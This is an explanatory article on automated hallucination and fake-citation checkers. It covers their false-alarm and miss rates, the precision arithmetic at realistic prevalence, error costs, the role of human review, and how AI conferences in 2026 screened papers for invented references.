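# Human oversight of automated hallucination checkers: false alarms, missed errors and who decides

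## What hallucination checkers do and how they go wrong

A hallucination checker is a program that tests whether an AI-written statement is supported by its sources, or whether a work cited in the text exists. The text usually comes from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that their sources do not support, including citations of works that do not exist. Many developers give the model relevant documents to write from, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, which makes hallucinations rarer but does not eliminate them. An invented date in a summary looks like the correct dates around it, and few readers open the source to compare.

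A checker makes that comparison automatically, but it also makes mistakes. It may pass an invented figure or flag a sentence that the source plainly supports. The harm from those mistakes depends on what happens after a flag. A person may review it and decide what to do, or software may delete the sentence, withhold the answer or trigger a penalty before anyone has looked.

### From an answer to a flag

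Most checkers that work from a source document follow similar steps. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes a typical one. The program splits an answer into claims, each meant to hold one factual statement, and matches every claim to the source passage that shares its most distinctive words. It then prompts a language model with the claim, the source and the question of whether the source supports the claim. The support score, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The program flags any claim that scores below 0.50. Other checkers use a hallucination score, often one minus the support score, and flag claims that score above a threshold.

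In one recorded case, the source said that a woman could receive 15 years in prison, and the AI answer added that police had arrested her on March 26. The source gives no arrest date, and the claim scored 0.00. But the program had left the date and the prison term in a single claim, so the flag also covered the prison term, which the source supports, and deleting the claim removed both.

Errors can enter at any of these steps. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, report that their checker, HallDetect, has most trouble with pronouns. When splitting separates "she" from the person it refers to, the checker finds contradictions that are not there. Splitting the source can also make a checker miss errors. Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, compare text in windows of 320 tokens (words or pieces of words),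 so their program cannot detect an inconsistency that crosses the edge of a window.

Checkers also make mistakes with numbers. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic checker with human labels on a sample of 50 outputs about company finances. For the most overt class of error, six of the checker's seven false alarms were about figures that the model had copied correctly but written in a form such as "$X million". The checker also missed 46.6% of the errors that depended on the absolute size of a figure.

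### The main kinds of checker

Checkers differ mostly in how they produce the score. An entailment model is a classifier trained on pairs of texts to estimate whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. In *HalluScan* (2026), the classifier compares each claim with its most relevant passage, and the answer's score is an average over all its claims. HallDetect cuts the source into pieces at five scales, from the whole document down to sixteenths. For each claim, it subtracts the strongest contradiction it finds from the strongest support. If the result for any claim is zero or less, it flags the whole answer.

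Suppose an answer has nine well-supported claims and one that the source contradicts. Averaging the claims' scores gives a hallucination score of about 0.1, which a threshold of 0.5 lets through, while HallDetect's rule flags the answer. But this rule also causes false alarms. On summaries of news articles, HallDetect caught at least 96% of the hallucinated ones, but only 58 to 64% of its flags were correct. On summaries of dialogues, only about a fifth of its flags were correct.

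Another approach, called language model as judge, gives a general language model written instructions to list the claims in an answer and check each one. The judge in *HalluHard* (2026) also searches the web for evidence, and searches again when it finds too little, so it can check answers that come with no source attached. Judges can flag errors very readily. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave three of them 176 answers in which human annotators had found no hallucination, and the judges cleared 25.6%, 21.6% and 2.3% of these. The answers were hard cases, since another checker had already flagged every one, and the annotators may have overlooked some errors. Even so, the three judges disagreed too much with one another for any of them to serve as a measure of truth. In *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, Langfuse, a company that makes monitoring software for language-model applications,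 recommends using judges to follow trends and choose which outputs to look at, and warns that a judge can share blind spots with the model it checks.

A program can check a citation by searching one or more bibliographic databases for its title, authors and year, and flagging it if no record matches. A missing record is only indirect evidence that the reference is fabricated, because a genuine book may be absent from the database or a typing error may prevent a match.

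The last group of checkers needs no source and measures the writing model's uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. *HALT*, by Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), feeds the 20 highest probabilities at each step into a small network trained to recognize the sequences typical of wrong answers. Other methods have the model answer several times and measure how much the answers differ. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, by Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), trains a classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word.

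It is unclear how well such signals work outside the laboratory. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 methods, most of which rely on the model's internal activations or its uncertainty. On RAGTruth, a collection of expert-annotated answers written from retrieved documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. On the popular benchmark HaluEval, by contrast, a crude comparison of wording reached 0.98 without access to the model, because the correct and hallucinated answers differ in style. Goswami and Kurra's best result, precision and recall both above 97% on question answering, comes from HaluEval, so it may partly reflect style as well. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a classifier on two sets of questions, and it did little better than chance on a third.

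### Grounded and true

A claim is grounded when the source material supports it, whether or not the source is right. Researchers usually call this property faithfulness and contrast it with factuality, meaning truth. A claim can have either property without the other.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a summary that adds a true detail missing from its source. A BBC article described how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, though the year isn't in the article. The journalist who wrote the human summary had added it too. A checker that compares the summary with the article ought to flag "2016", and an editor who deletes every flagged detail will lose a correct fact.

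The opposite mismatch occurs when a claim is grounded in its source but false. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put two fake research reports about it on a preprint server. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot soon described the disease as rare and intriguing, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. A checker given the relevant passage of a fake report as its source will pass a chatbot's summary of the disease. The verdict is correct in that the passage supports the summary, but it is useless to a patient because the disease doesn't exist.

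Checking for truth takes the same steps as checking for groundedness but uses different evidence. *Listen to the Context* (2025) explains that a groundedness check uses the passages the writing model received, while a truth check uses the results of searching a wider body of knowledge. Opinions differ on which evidence a checker should use. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that a correct statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the retrieved documents lack it. Langfuse takes a stricter view because an application that promises sourced answers cannot verify anything outside its sources. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material their summarizers added from outside the article was wrong, which gives some support to the stricter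 view. Those were 2020 models, though, and the share may well be lower now.

A source can also partly support a claim. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, a passage on chestnuts says that most nuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the model claimed that this period is the best time to harvest. The claim's entailment score was 0.61, which seems about right for a reasonable inference that the passage does not quite state. More than 40% of the claims they scored fell between 0.1 and 0.9. Somebody has to choose the threshold that turns these scores into verdicts of supported or unsupported.

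### Four outcomes and their arithmetic

A checker's verdict on a claim can turn out in four ways. It may flag a hallucination (a correct flag) or pass one (a miss); it may flag a sound claim (a false alarm) or pass one (a correct pass). Take 1,000 claims of which 30 are hallucinations, and a checker that flags 90% of the hallucinations and 10% of the sound claims:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
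| Hallucinations | 27 correct flags | 3 misses | 30 |
| Sound claims | 97 false alarms | 873 correct passes | 970 |
| Total | 124 | 876 | 1,000 |

Four rates summarize the table. Prevalence is the share of all claims that are hallucinations, 30 of 1,000 or 3%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the checker flags, 27 of 30 or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound claims that it flags, 97 of 970 or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations, 27 of 124 or about 22%.

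When a checker catches 90% of hallucinations and correctly passes 90% of sound claims, nearly four in five of its flags are wrong, because sound claims outnumber hallucinations by more than 32 to one. Lowering the false-positive rate from 10% to 2% leaves about 19 false alarms per 1,000 claims and raises precision, the share of flags that are correct, to about 58%. Raising recall to 100% while keeping the false-positive rate at 10% raises precision only to about 24%.

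In general, with prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The same relation is easier to use as odds. The ratio of correct flags to false alarms equals the ratio of hallucinations to sound claims multiplied by R/F. In the example, that is 30/970 times 9, or 27 to 97. R/F is a property of the checker, but prevalence depends on where it is used, so a checker with excellent results on a test set that is half hallucinations can perform badly on ordinary text. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-generated images, calculates that at a prevalence of 1%, one detector would reach a precision of 57%, while a combination of detectors with a false-positive rate 9.4 times as high would reach 13%. It advises practitioners to derive thresholds from their own prevalence. Prevalence matters for citation checkers too. *HALLMARK*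 (2026), a benchmark for them, estimates that where 2% of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 flags from the language model GPT-5.1 would be false alarms.

Raising the minimum support score a claim must reach catches more hallucinations but also causes more false alarms. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their checker's support scores with human annotations on 6,921 claims, of which 1,206 overlapped a hallucination. At a minimum of 0.50, the checker correctly flagged 1,035 claims, raised 1,549 false alarms and missed 171 hallucinations, for a recall of 86% and a precision of 40%. At 0.90, recall rose to 91% and false alarms to 2,217; at 0.10, they fell to 79% and 1,098. Precision at 0.50 was as high as 40% partly because the claims came from answers that another checker had already flagged, so 17% of them were hallucinations. If recall and the false-positive rate (27%) stayed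 the same in text where 3% of claims were hallucinations, precision would be about 9%.

### What each error costs

The threshold ought to depend on what the errors cost. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and let p be the probability that a given claim is a hallucination. Flagging the claim does harm only if it is sound, so the expected cost of a flag is (1 − p)C_F. Passing it does harm only if it is a hallucination, at an expected cost of pC_M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when pC_M is greater than (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to

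p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the rule is to flag any claim that is more likely than not a hallucination. The threshold falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. The rule also applies to a set of flags as a whole. In the 1,000-claim example, the checker catches 27 hallucinations and raises 97 false alarms, so its flags are worth having only if a miss is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 2%, that ratio drops to about 0.7.

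The rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that p is a real probability, so that three in ten of all claims with a score of 0.3 turn out to be hallucinations. Statisticians call such scores calibrated, and many checkers don't produce them. Mulakkayala and colleagues caution that their support score is not calibrated. If it were, over 90% of claims with support below 0.10 would be hallucinations, but the annotators had marked 46% as hallucinations. Goswami and Kurra add a separate calibration step, after which the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was about one percentage point. The second assumption is that a flag averts the whole cost of the hallucination, which is false if the person who receives the flag ignores it. The rule also allows only two choices, flag or pass. Sending a doubtful claim to a person adds a third, with its own cost.

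Misses and false alarms usually harm different people. Mrykhin and Malykh point out that misses lead users to trust unreliable output, while false alarms suppress correct answers. A missed error in a medical summary can harm the patient, and one in a legal brief can harm the client and the lawyer who signed it. A false alarm may take a reviewer's time, deprive a reader of a sound answer, or put an honest author under suspicion. The company that sets the threshold may bear little of this harm directly. Oukelmoun and colleagues built HallDetect to favor recall because they consider a missed hallucination worse than a false alarm in auditing, the use they had in mind. That seems right for an auditor who can dismiss a bad flag in a minute, but the same setting would be hard to defend if every flag led to a penalty.

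### From advice to action

C_F therefore depends on what happens when the checker flags something. Uses range from decision support, where the checker informs a person who then decides, to autonomous use, where its verdict takes effect without a person deciding.

| Use | What follows a flag | What a false alarm does |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate | The reader sees a warning beside the claim | Casts doubt on a sound claim |
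| Queue for review | A reviewer examines the claim | Takes up the reviewer's time |
| Hold | The text waits until someone releases it | Delays a sound text |
| Rewrite | Software deletes or replaces the claim | Removes or distorts correct content |
| Block | The user receives no answer | Withholds a correct answer |
| Punish | The author faces a rejection or a sanction | Penalizes someone who did nothing wrong |

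Holding a text is only partly automatic, because a person still decides what happens to it. What a check can do also depends on when it runs. Langfuse's own scores arrive after the answer has gone out, so they can fill a review queue but can't stop the answer. A check that must stop an answer, which engineers call a guardrail, has to run before the user sees the answer.

Fadeeva and colleagues had people review the least reliable automated labels in their own data set. A language model with web search had labeled claims as true, false or unverifiable. About 90% of the "true" labels were right, but only about 40% of the "false" and "unverifiable" ones were, so people rechecked every claim in those two groups. For one of the models under study, they rechecked 359 claims, which raised the accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91%. Goswami and Kurra instead let the checker give no verdict on the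 cases where it was least confident, about a tenth of the total. This raised precision on summaries from 71% to 80%, and they recommend keeping a person involved for such cases.

Low precision affects answers more directly when a program rewrites them automatically. Mulakkayala and colleagues let their program delete, replace or reword flagged claims, and it edited 83.5% of the answers in which annotators had found nothing wrong. Some of those edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the data don't show how many. Other edits made answers worse, as when one version of the program replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about the menu, which was grounded but irrelevant.

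Oukelmoun and colleagues recommend using their checker to support human oversight, not replace it. But reviewers may still accept the checker's verdicts without enough independent checking. This tendency is called automation bias, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) associates it with time pressure, mental overload and lack of expertise. If a reviewer approves every flag, the checker is effectively operating autonomously. Reviewers may also develop alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after receiving many that need no action. In the 1,000-claim example, 97 of the 124 flags a reviewer opened would be false alarms.

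## Citation checkers tested for false alarms

False alarms should be easier to count for citation checkers than for programs that judge whether a source supports a sentence, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. Kayoon Kim, Wieland Brendel and Patrik Reizinger built *HALLMARK* to count these false alarms. It contains 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 describe real papers, nearly all from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 are hallucinated citations of 14 types.

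Most of the hallucinated entries are altered copies of real ones. Kim and colleagues gave a paper another paper's authors, listed the wrong conference, or replaced its DOI (the permanent identifier that leads to a publication) with one that leads nowhere. In some entries, a word or two of the title is wrong, so "Attention Is All You Need" becomes "Attention Is All You Want". Other entries are entirely invented, and 108 come from real papers that cited works that don't exist.

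The main test used 1,119 of the entries and 13 independent checkers. One checker only tests whether the DOI works. The other 12 are general language models, which were given the same instructions and judged each entry without looking anything up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the hallucinated entries and flagged 5.0% of the genuine ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% and flagged 16.1%. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% but flagged 70.2% of the genuine entries.

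The misses were mostly subtle errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught every invented conference name, but only 45% of the swapped author lists and 58% of the slightly altered titles. Models can't detect these changes without the exact record.

The measured false-positive rates varied between runs and with the wording of the prompt. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May and again in September 2026, with the same prompt and settings, and its rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. On a smaller sample, shortening the instructions cut GPT-5.1's rate from 58% to 21%. The models' ranking hardly changed with the wording, so it is more reliable than any single rate.

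### Precision at realistic prevalence

Just over half of the entries in the main test are hallucinated, far more than in real reference lists. *HALLMARK* assumes that 2% of references at a conference are hallucinated. At that rate, 10,000 references would include 200 hallucinated and 9,800 genuine ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 47.6% of the 200 (95) and wrongly flag 5.0% of the 9,800 (490), so about 16% of its 585 flags would be correct. Sonnet 4.6 would catch 183 and raise 1,578 false alarms, so about 10% of its flags would be correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 would catch 182 and raise 6,880 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

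At a prevalence of 1%, the number of hallucinated references halves to 100, and the other 9,900 are genuine. Gemini would then make 48 correct flags and 495 false alarms, Sonnet 92 and 1,594, and DeepSeek 91 and 6,950. Precision falls by nearly half for all three.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 8.8% |
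| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| DOI look-up only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

The lower prevalence estimate is probably closer to the truth. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their own program, RefChecker, to audit accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences and the computer security conference USENIX Security. Usually, fewer than 1% of references were likely hallucinations. The likely hallucinations were concentrated enough that about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 contained at least two.

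Other estimates vary by field. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues that put the 2025 rate at 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in the medical archive PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. The 2% assumption is therefore about right for SSRN but several times too high for arXiv. If the rate were 0.5%, Sonnet's precision would be 2.8%, or about 35 false alarms for every hallucination it caught.

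Recall may be better in practice than on *HALLMARK*, because real hallucinated citations tend to be cruder than the altered copies. Of the 72 real cases that Kim and colleagues classified, 40 were entirely made up. But if 1% of citations are hallucinated, even perfect recall would raise Sonnet's precision from only 5.4% to 5.9%.

This is why Kim and colleagues say that the false-positive rate mostly determines whether a checker can be deployed. They estimate that a conference the size of NeurIPS, with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each, has half a million references to check. If 1% are hallucinated, Sonnet would raise about 80,000 false alarms. At three minutes each, reviewers would spend 4,000 hours checking correct references.

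The DOI look-up had the lowest false-positive rate of all 13 checkers, but its precision was lower than Sonnet's because its recall was so low. Precision depends on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate usually matters more because it varies by a factor of 16 across the checkers, while recall varies by a factor of about four.

### When higher recall is worth the false alarms

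The choice also depends on how harmful a miss is and how much time reviewers have. If 2% of references are hallucinated, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Sonnet 4.6 would catch 88 more of them per 10,000 references checked and add 1,088 false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% are hallucinated, a miss would have to be 25 times as bad.

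A conference that relies on volunteer reviewers might reject that trade, but an author checking a bibliography before submission could reasonably accept it. In a list of 50 genuine references, Sonnet would flag about eight. The author probably already has most of those papers and can clear them in a few minutes, whereas a missed hallucination could get the submission rejected. *HALLMARK* recommends favoring recall for such self-checks, for batches where hallucinations are common, and wherever a missed fabrication does far more harm than an extra flag. If 30% of the references in a batch were hallucinated, about 71% of Sonnet's flags would be correct.

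Kim and colleagues also favor recall when a later human review can filter out the false alarms. This assumes that reviewers check each flag carefully, which is harder to count on when nearly all the flags are wrong.

One of their recommendations for this situation, DeepSeek-V3.2, looks out of date. It made sense on the May results, when Sonnet's recall was only 78%. On the September results, Sonnet catches slightly more hallucinations than DeepSeek and raises less than a quarter as many false alarms, so it is the better choice of the two however one weighs missed hallucinations against false alarms.

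### Missing records and failed look-ups

Letting a model search bibliographic databases can increase its false alarms. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 up to five look-ups per entry, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-positive rate also rose from 41% to 48%. Giving Sonnet 4.6 a look-up tool raised its false-positive rate from 13% to 43%. Both models tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no record of it, even though a real paper is often missing from one database and listed in another.

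To separate this habit from the models themselves, Kim and colleagues searched three databases for every title and applied different rules to the same results:

| Rule for flagging an entry | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half of the databases have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Flagging a citation only when none of the three databases has the paper cuts false alarms by a factor of 15. But recall also falls sharply, because a citation with a real title and the wrong authors or venue still produces a match. A checker therefore also needs to compare the citation's authors, year and venue with the matching record.

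Look-ups can also fail for technical reasons. During the *HALLMARK* tests, the database Semantic Scholar rejected the team's access key on every request. A checker that treats a failed request as "no record found" would flag real citations as fabricated during an outage.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects the study's first version, which reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced and presented this as evidence of widespread hallucination. İlter rechecked the 939 citations behind that figure and found that none was fabricated. One cause of the false alarms was a faulty search pattern that picked up extra characters after valid DOIs, which made them fail.

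The second audit took the references from the papers' source files instead of their PDFs, never counted a failed look-up as proof that a work did not exist, and ended with a manual check. It found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first audit had extracted no citations. Nine of the 13 also combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of those.

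### Papers newer than the model

A language model that judges citations from memory is also less reliable on papers published after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 hallucinated entries. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% on the older papers to 76% on the newer ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, it rose from 15% to 76%. Eight of the 12 language models flagged more than half of the genuine recent papers.

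Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent checkers on older papers, had a false alarm rate of 25% on recent papers, up from 5% on older ones. It caught 63% of the hallucinated citations in the recent set. At that rate, if 2% of all citations were hallucinated, about 5% of the citations it flagged would be hallucinated, down from 16% on older papers. This is a serious drawback for a conference, since new papers tend to cite recent work.

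Only Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 kept their false-positive rates steady, at about 7% and 12% in the May run. They may have memorized the papers, since they had the latest training cutoffs in that comparison and the genuine entries came from DBLP, a public computer science bibliography that may have been in their training data. Both wrongly flagged about 95% of genuine biomedical papers from 2026. Across the 11 models in that test, 89% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the date was in the future.

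Reminding a model of its cutoff reduces false alarms on recent papers, but it also makes the model decline to judge many entries. Kim and colleagues added an instruction to answer "uncertain" when a paper might be too new. GPT-5.1 then raised no false alarms on recent papers, but it gave no verdict on 94% of the recent entries and 53% of the older ones. Sonnet declined to judge 49% of the recent entries and 9% of the older ones, and its false-positive rate on the recent papers it did judge fell from 19% to 10%. Database searches don't fully solve the problem either, because new papers can take weeks or months to appear.

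### A two-stage cascade

*HALLMARK*'s best results come from a cascade, in which a rule-based program that needs little compute handles the clear cases and passes the rest to a language model. The first stage, bibtex-updater, searches several databases for the title and first author, picks the closest record and compares it with the citation field by field. It flags contradictions and treats absence from a single database as a reason for doubt, not proof. On its own, bibtex-updater caught 82.0% of the hallucinated entries, with a false-positive rate of 5.1%.

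In the cascade, this program passed 498 of the 1,119 entries, flagged 384 and marked 237 as uncertain. Sonnet 4.6 then examined those 237, with up to five look-ups each. It flagged 151, cleared two and left 84 unresolved. If the unresolved entries are counted as flags, the cascade caught 99.0% of the hallucinated entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. At those rates, about 35% of flags would be correct if 2% of entries were hallucinated, and about 21% if 1% were.

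The improvement comes from sorting the entries first. When Sonnet handled every entry itself and could call bibtex-updater as a tool, recall was also 99.0%, but the false-positive rate was 43.1%. In the cascade, the first stage had already cleared nearly all the genuine entries, so Sonnet had few left to flag by mistake.

Kim and colleagues present the cascade's score as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The benchmark's error categories partly mirror the program's checks, so the program may do worse on errors its designers didn't anticipate. There is some evidence that it does more than reproduce the benchmark's labels. An audit found that the team had mislabeled 52 real papers as hallucinated, and bibtex-updater had judged 40 of them genuine.

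Results from another field better indicate how much the score might drop. Bibtex-updater could not reach a verdict on 71% of genuine biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, so the cascade sent far more of them to Sonnet, and its false-positive rate rose to 18.9%. With a recall of 97.5%, the cascade's precision at 2% prevalence would be between 9% and 10%, slightly below Sonnet's precision alone on machine-learning papers.

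### What counts as a hallucinated citation

All these rates depend on which errors count as hallucinations. Few people would call a mistyped year a hallucination, for example. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found that most suspicious references were mismatched records, valid variants or ordinary mistakes. Only 30 references, in 14 papers, contained fabricated information.

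The definitions in use differ on how to treat real works cited with wrong details. Russinovich and colleagues count nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists, but ignore differences in venue or year. *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, defines a reference as fake unless its title, authors, web address and venue match the official record character for character. The 2026 instructions to area chairs at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, are much narrower, counting a reference only if nobody can find a document with a similar title.

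| Definition | Work does not exist | Real work, wrong authors | Real work, wrong venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HALLMARK* | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Yuan and colleagues | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Counts | Counts if substantial | Does not count |
| ICML 2026 | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |

Two other conferences leave more room for interpretation. ICLR's account of its 2026 review process groups references to nonexistent works with references whose bibliographic details are "egregiously incorrect." ACL made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them.

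Four of Kim and colleagues' 14 types of hallucinated entry describe real works, such as a paper credited to the wrong conference or a preprint presented as a conference paper, and these make up about a quarter of the hallucinated entries. To measure how much this matters, the team rescored 20 checkers and combinations of checkers on a separate set of 831 entries. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four possible outcomes into a score where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

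| How the four types count | Cascade | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| As hallucinations | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out of the test | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| As genuine citations | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The cascade flags 99% of these citations and bibtex-updater flags 60%. If those flags count as false alarms, bibtex-updater moves ahead of the cascade, and 16 of the 20 configurations change rank. Which score to use depends on the purpose. A copy editor would want to know about a wrong venue, but a program chair looking for fabricated citations would be misled by a flag that did not distinguish them from citations with a wrong venue.

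### Other tests and newer models

CiteAudit is a useful second test because it includes 2,889 genuine and 467 fake citations from real manuscripts. In version 3 of the paper, from May 2026, Yuan and colleagues' own checker caught 444 of the fakes and wrongly flagged 149 genuine citations, a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5.2%. The checker searches the web first, then scholarly databases if the web results are inconclusive. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reported better figures from an earlier version of the paper, with all 467 fakes caught and 100 false alarms. The language model that judges the evidence changed between versions, which may explain the difference.

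About three quarters of the checker's flags on this set were correct, but 14% of the citations in the set are fake. If only 1% were fake, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that about 16% of flags were correct. The same team built the checker and the test, as with *HALLMARK*'s cascade.

General models did much worse on the real citations. GPT-5.2 caught 366 of the fakes but also flagged 1,379 genuine citations, nearly half of the genuine ones. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 338 and flagged 1,358. On CiteAudit's other test set, where the researchers had created the fakes by altering clean records, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the fakes and flagged none of the 3,586 genuine citations. A checker that raises no false alarms on clean records may therefore still raise hundreds on references as people write them. Yuan and colleagues describe the two sets as strongly consistent,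 which is plainly wrong for false alarms. The statistical test they offer as support compares only how many fakes GPTZero caught.

Badalova and Mayr found similar results when they independently tested five citation checkers on 104 hand-checked references from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker, the most cautious of the five, still flagged 20 genuine references and missed 15 problematic ones. Common causes of error were misread references in PDFs and gaps in the databases.

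The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. RefChecker's result is also hard to reconcile with Russinovich and colleagues' audit. If RefChecker had wrongly flagged half of the genuine references in that audit, the audit could not have found rates below 1%. The most likely explanation is that Badalova and Mayr counted warnings about minor details that the audit's narrower definition excludes.

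Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested some newer models. On citations supplied as clean bibliography entries, GPT-5.5 caught 96.7% of the hallucinated ones and mislabeled 5.9% of the genuine ones as hallucinated. That is much better than GPT-5.1's result on *HALLMARK*, although the test sets and instructions differ. At 1% prevalence, GPT-5.5's precision would be about 14%. Opus 4.7 mislabeled only 2.3% of the genuine citations, but it caught fewer of the hallucinated ones (86.9%). Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabeled 2.5% of the genuine citations and caught fewer than half of the hallucinated ones.

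Li and colleagues also included 271 citations that a checker should label uncertain. Some give an author's nickname, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", and others add a page number or publisher that no database records for that paper. GPT-5.5 labeled 174 of them hallucinated. Li and colleagues' checker, CiteTracer, has a "potential" verdict for such cases and assigned it to all 271. It wrongly labeled 3.3% of the genuine citations as hallucinated.

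These citations were again altered copies of clean records, and GPT-5.2 had looked flawless on that kind of test. Li and colleagues also ran CiteTracer on 957 fabricated citations from papers that two conferences had rejected for such references. It labeled 929 of them hallucinated and the other 28 potential. This test could not produce a false alarm because it included no real citations. Li and colleagues advise checking every flag by hand before any editorial decision and warn against treating a bibliographic error as proof of misconduct.

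## How research conferences screened papers for invented references

For their 2026 meetings, several large AI conferences used software to screen authors' reference lists and rejected papers that cited works nobody could find. They all had people check the software's flags before rejecting a paper, as Li and colleagues advise. The conferences differed in how many people checked, which errors they counted and what happened to the authors.

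### What peer review had missed

The main argument for screening is that ordinary peer review lets invented references through. GPTZero, a company that sells detectors for AI-written text and fabricated citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 hallucinated citations from just over 50 papers in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, and say a human expert verified each one. Some were easy to spot, such as one credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith" and another to "Firstname Lastname and Others".

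Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that at least three reviewers had read each paper and that NeurIPS had told reviewers that year to flag hallucinations. Conferences on language technology had the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified about 300 affected papers. Half came from the 2025 meeting of EMNLP, a leading conference in that field, which had accepted more than 100 of them.

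GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and conferences have since hired it. But it published the NeurIPS citations, so anyone can look them up.

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference. That is a good reason to be careful about penalties, but it doesn't help a reader who can't find the cited work. GPTZero also warns that later researchers may copy a false citation from an accepted paper, assuming someone has checked it.

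### The procedure at ICLR 2026

ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, let authors use language models but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for the result. It treated hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics. At first it relied on area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers, to find such references. It also used detectors of AI-written text to help select papers for closer review. Because those detectors raise false alarms, ICLR promised to act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference.

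ICLR then looked for invented references directly. Its program extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. ICLR acknowledges that the program raised a considerable number of false alarms. If authors cited a foreign-language paper under their own English translation of its title, for instance, the program would flag the reference even though the paper was real.

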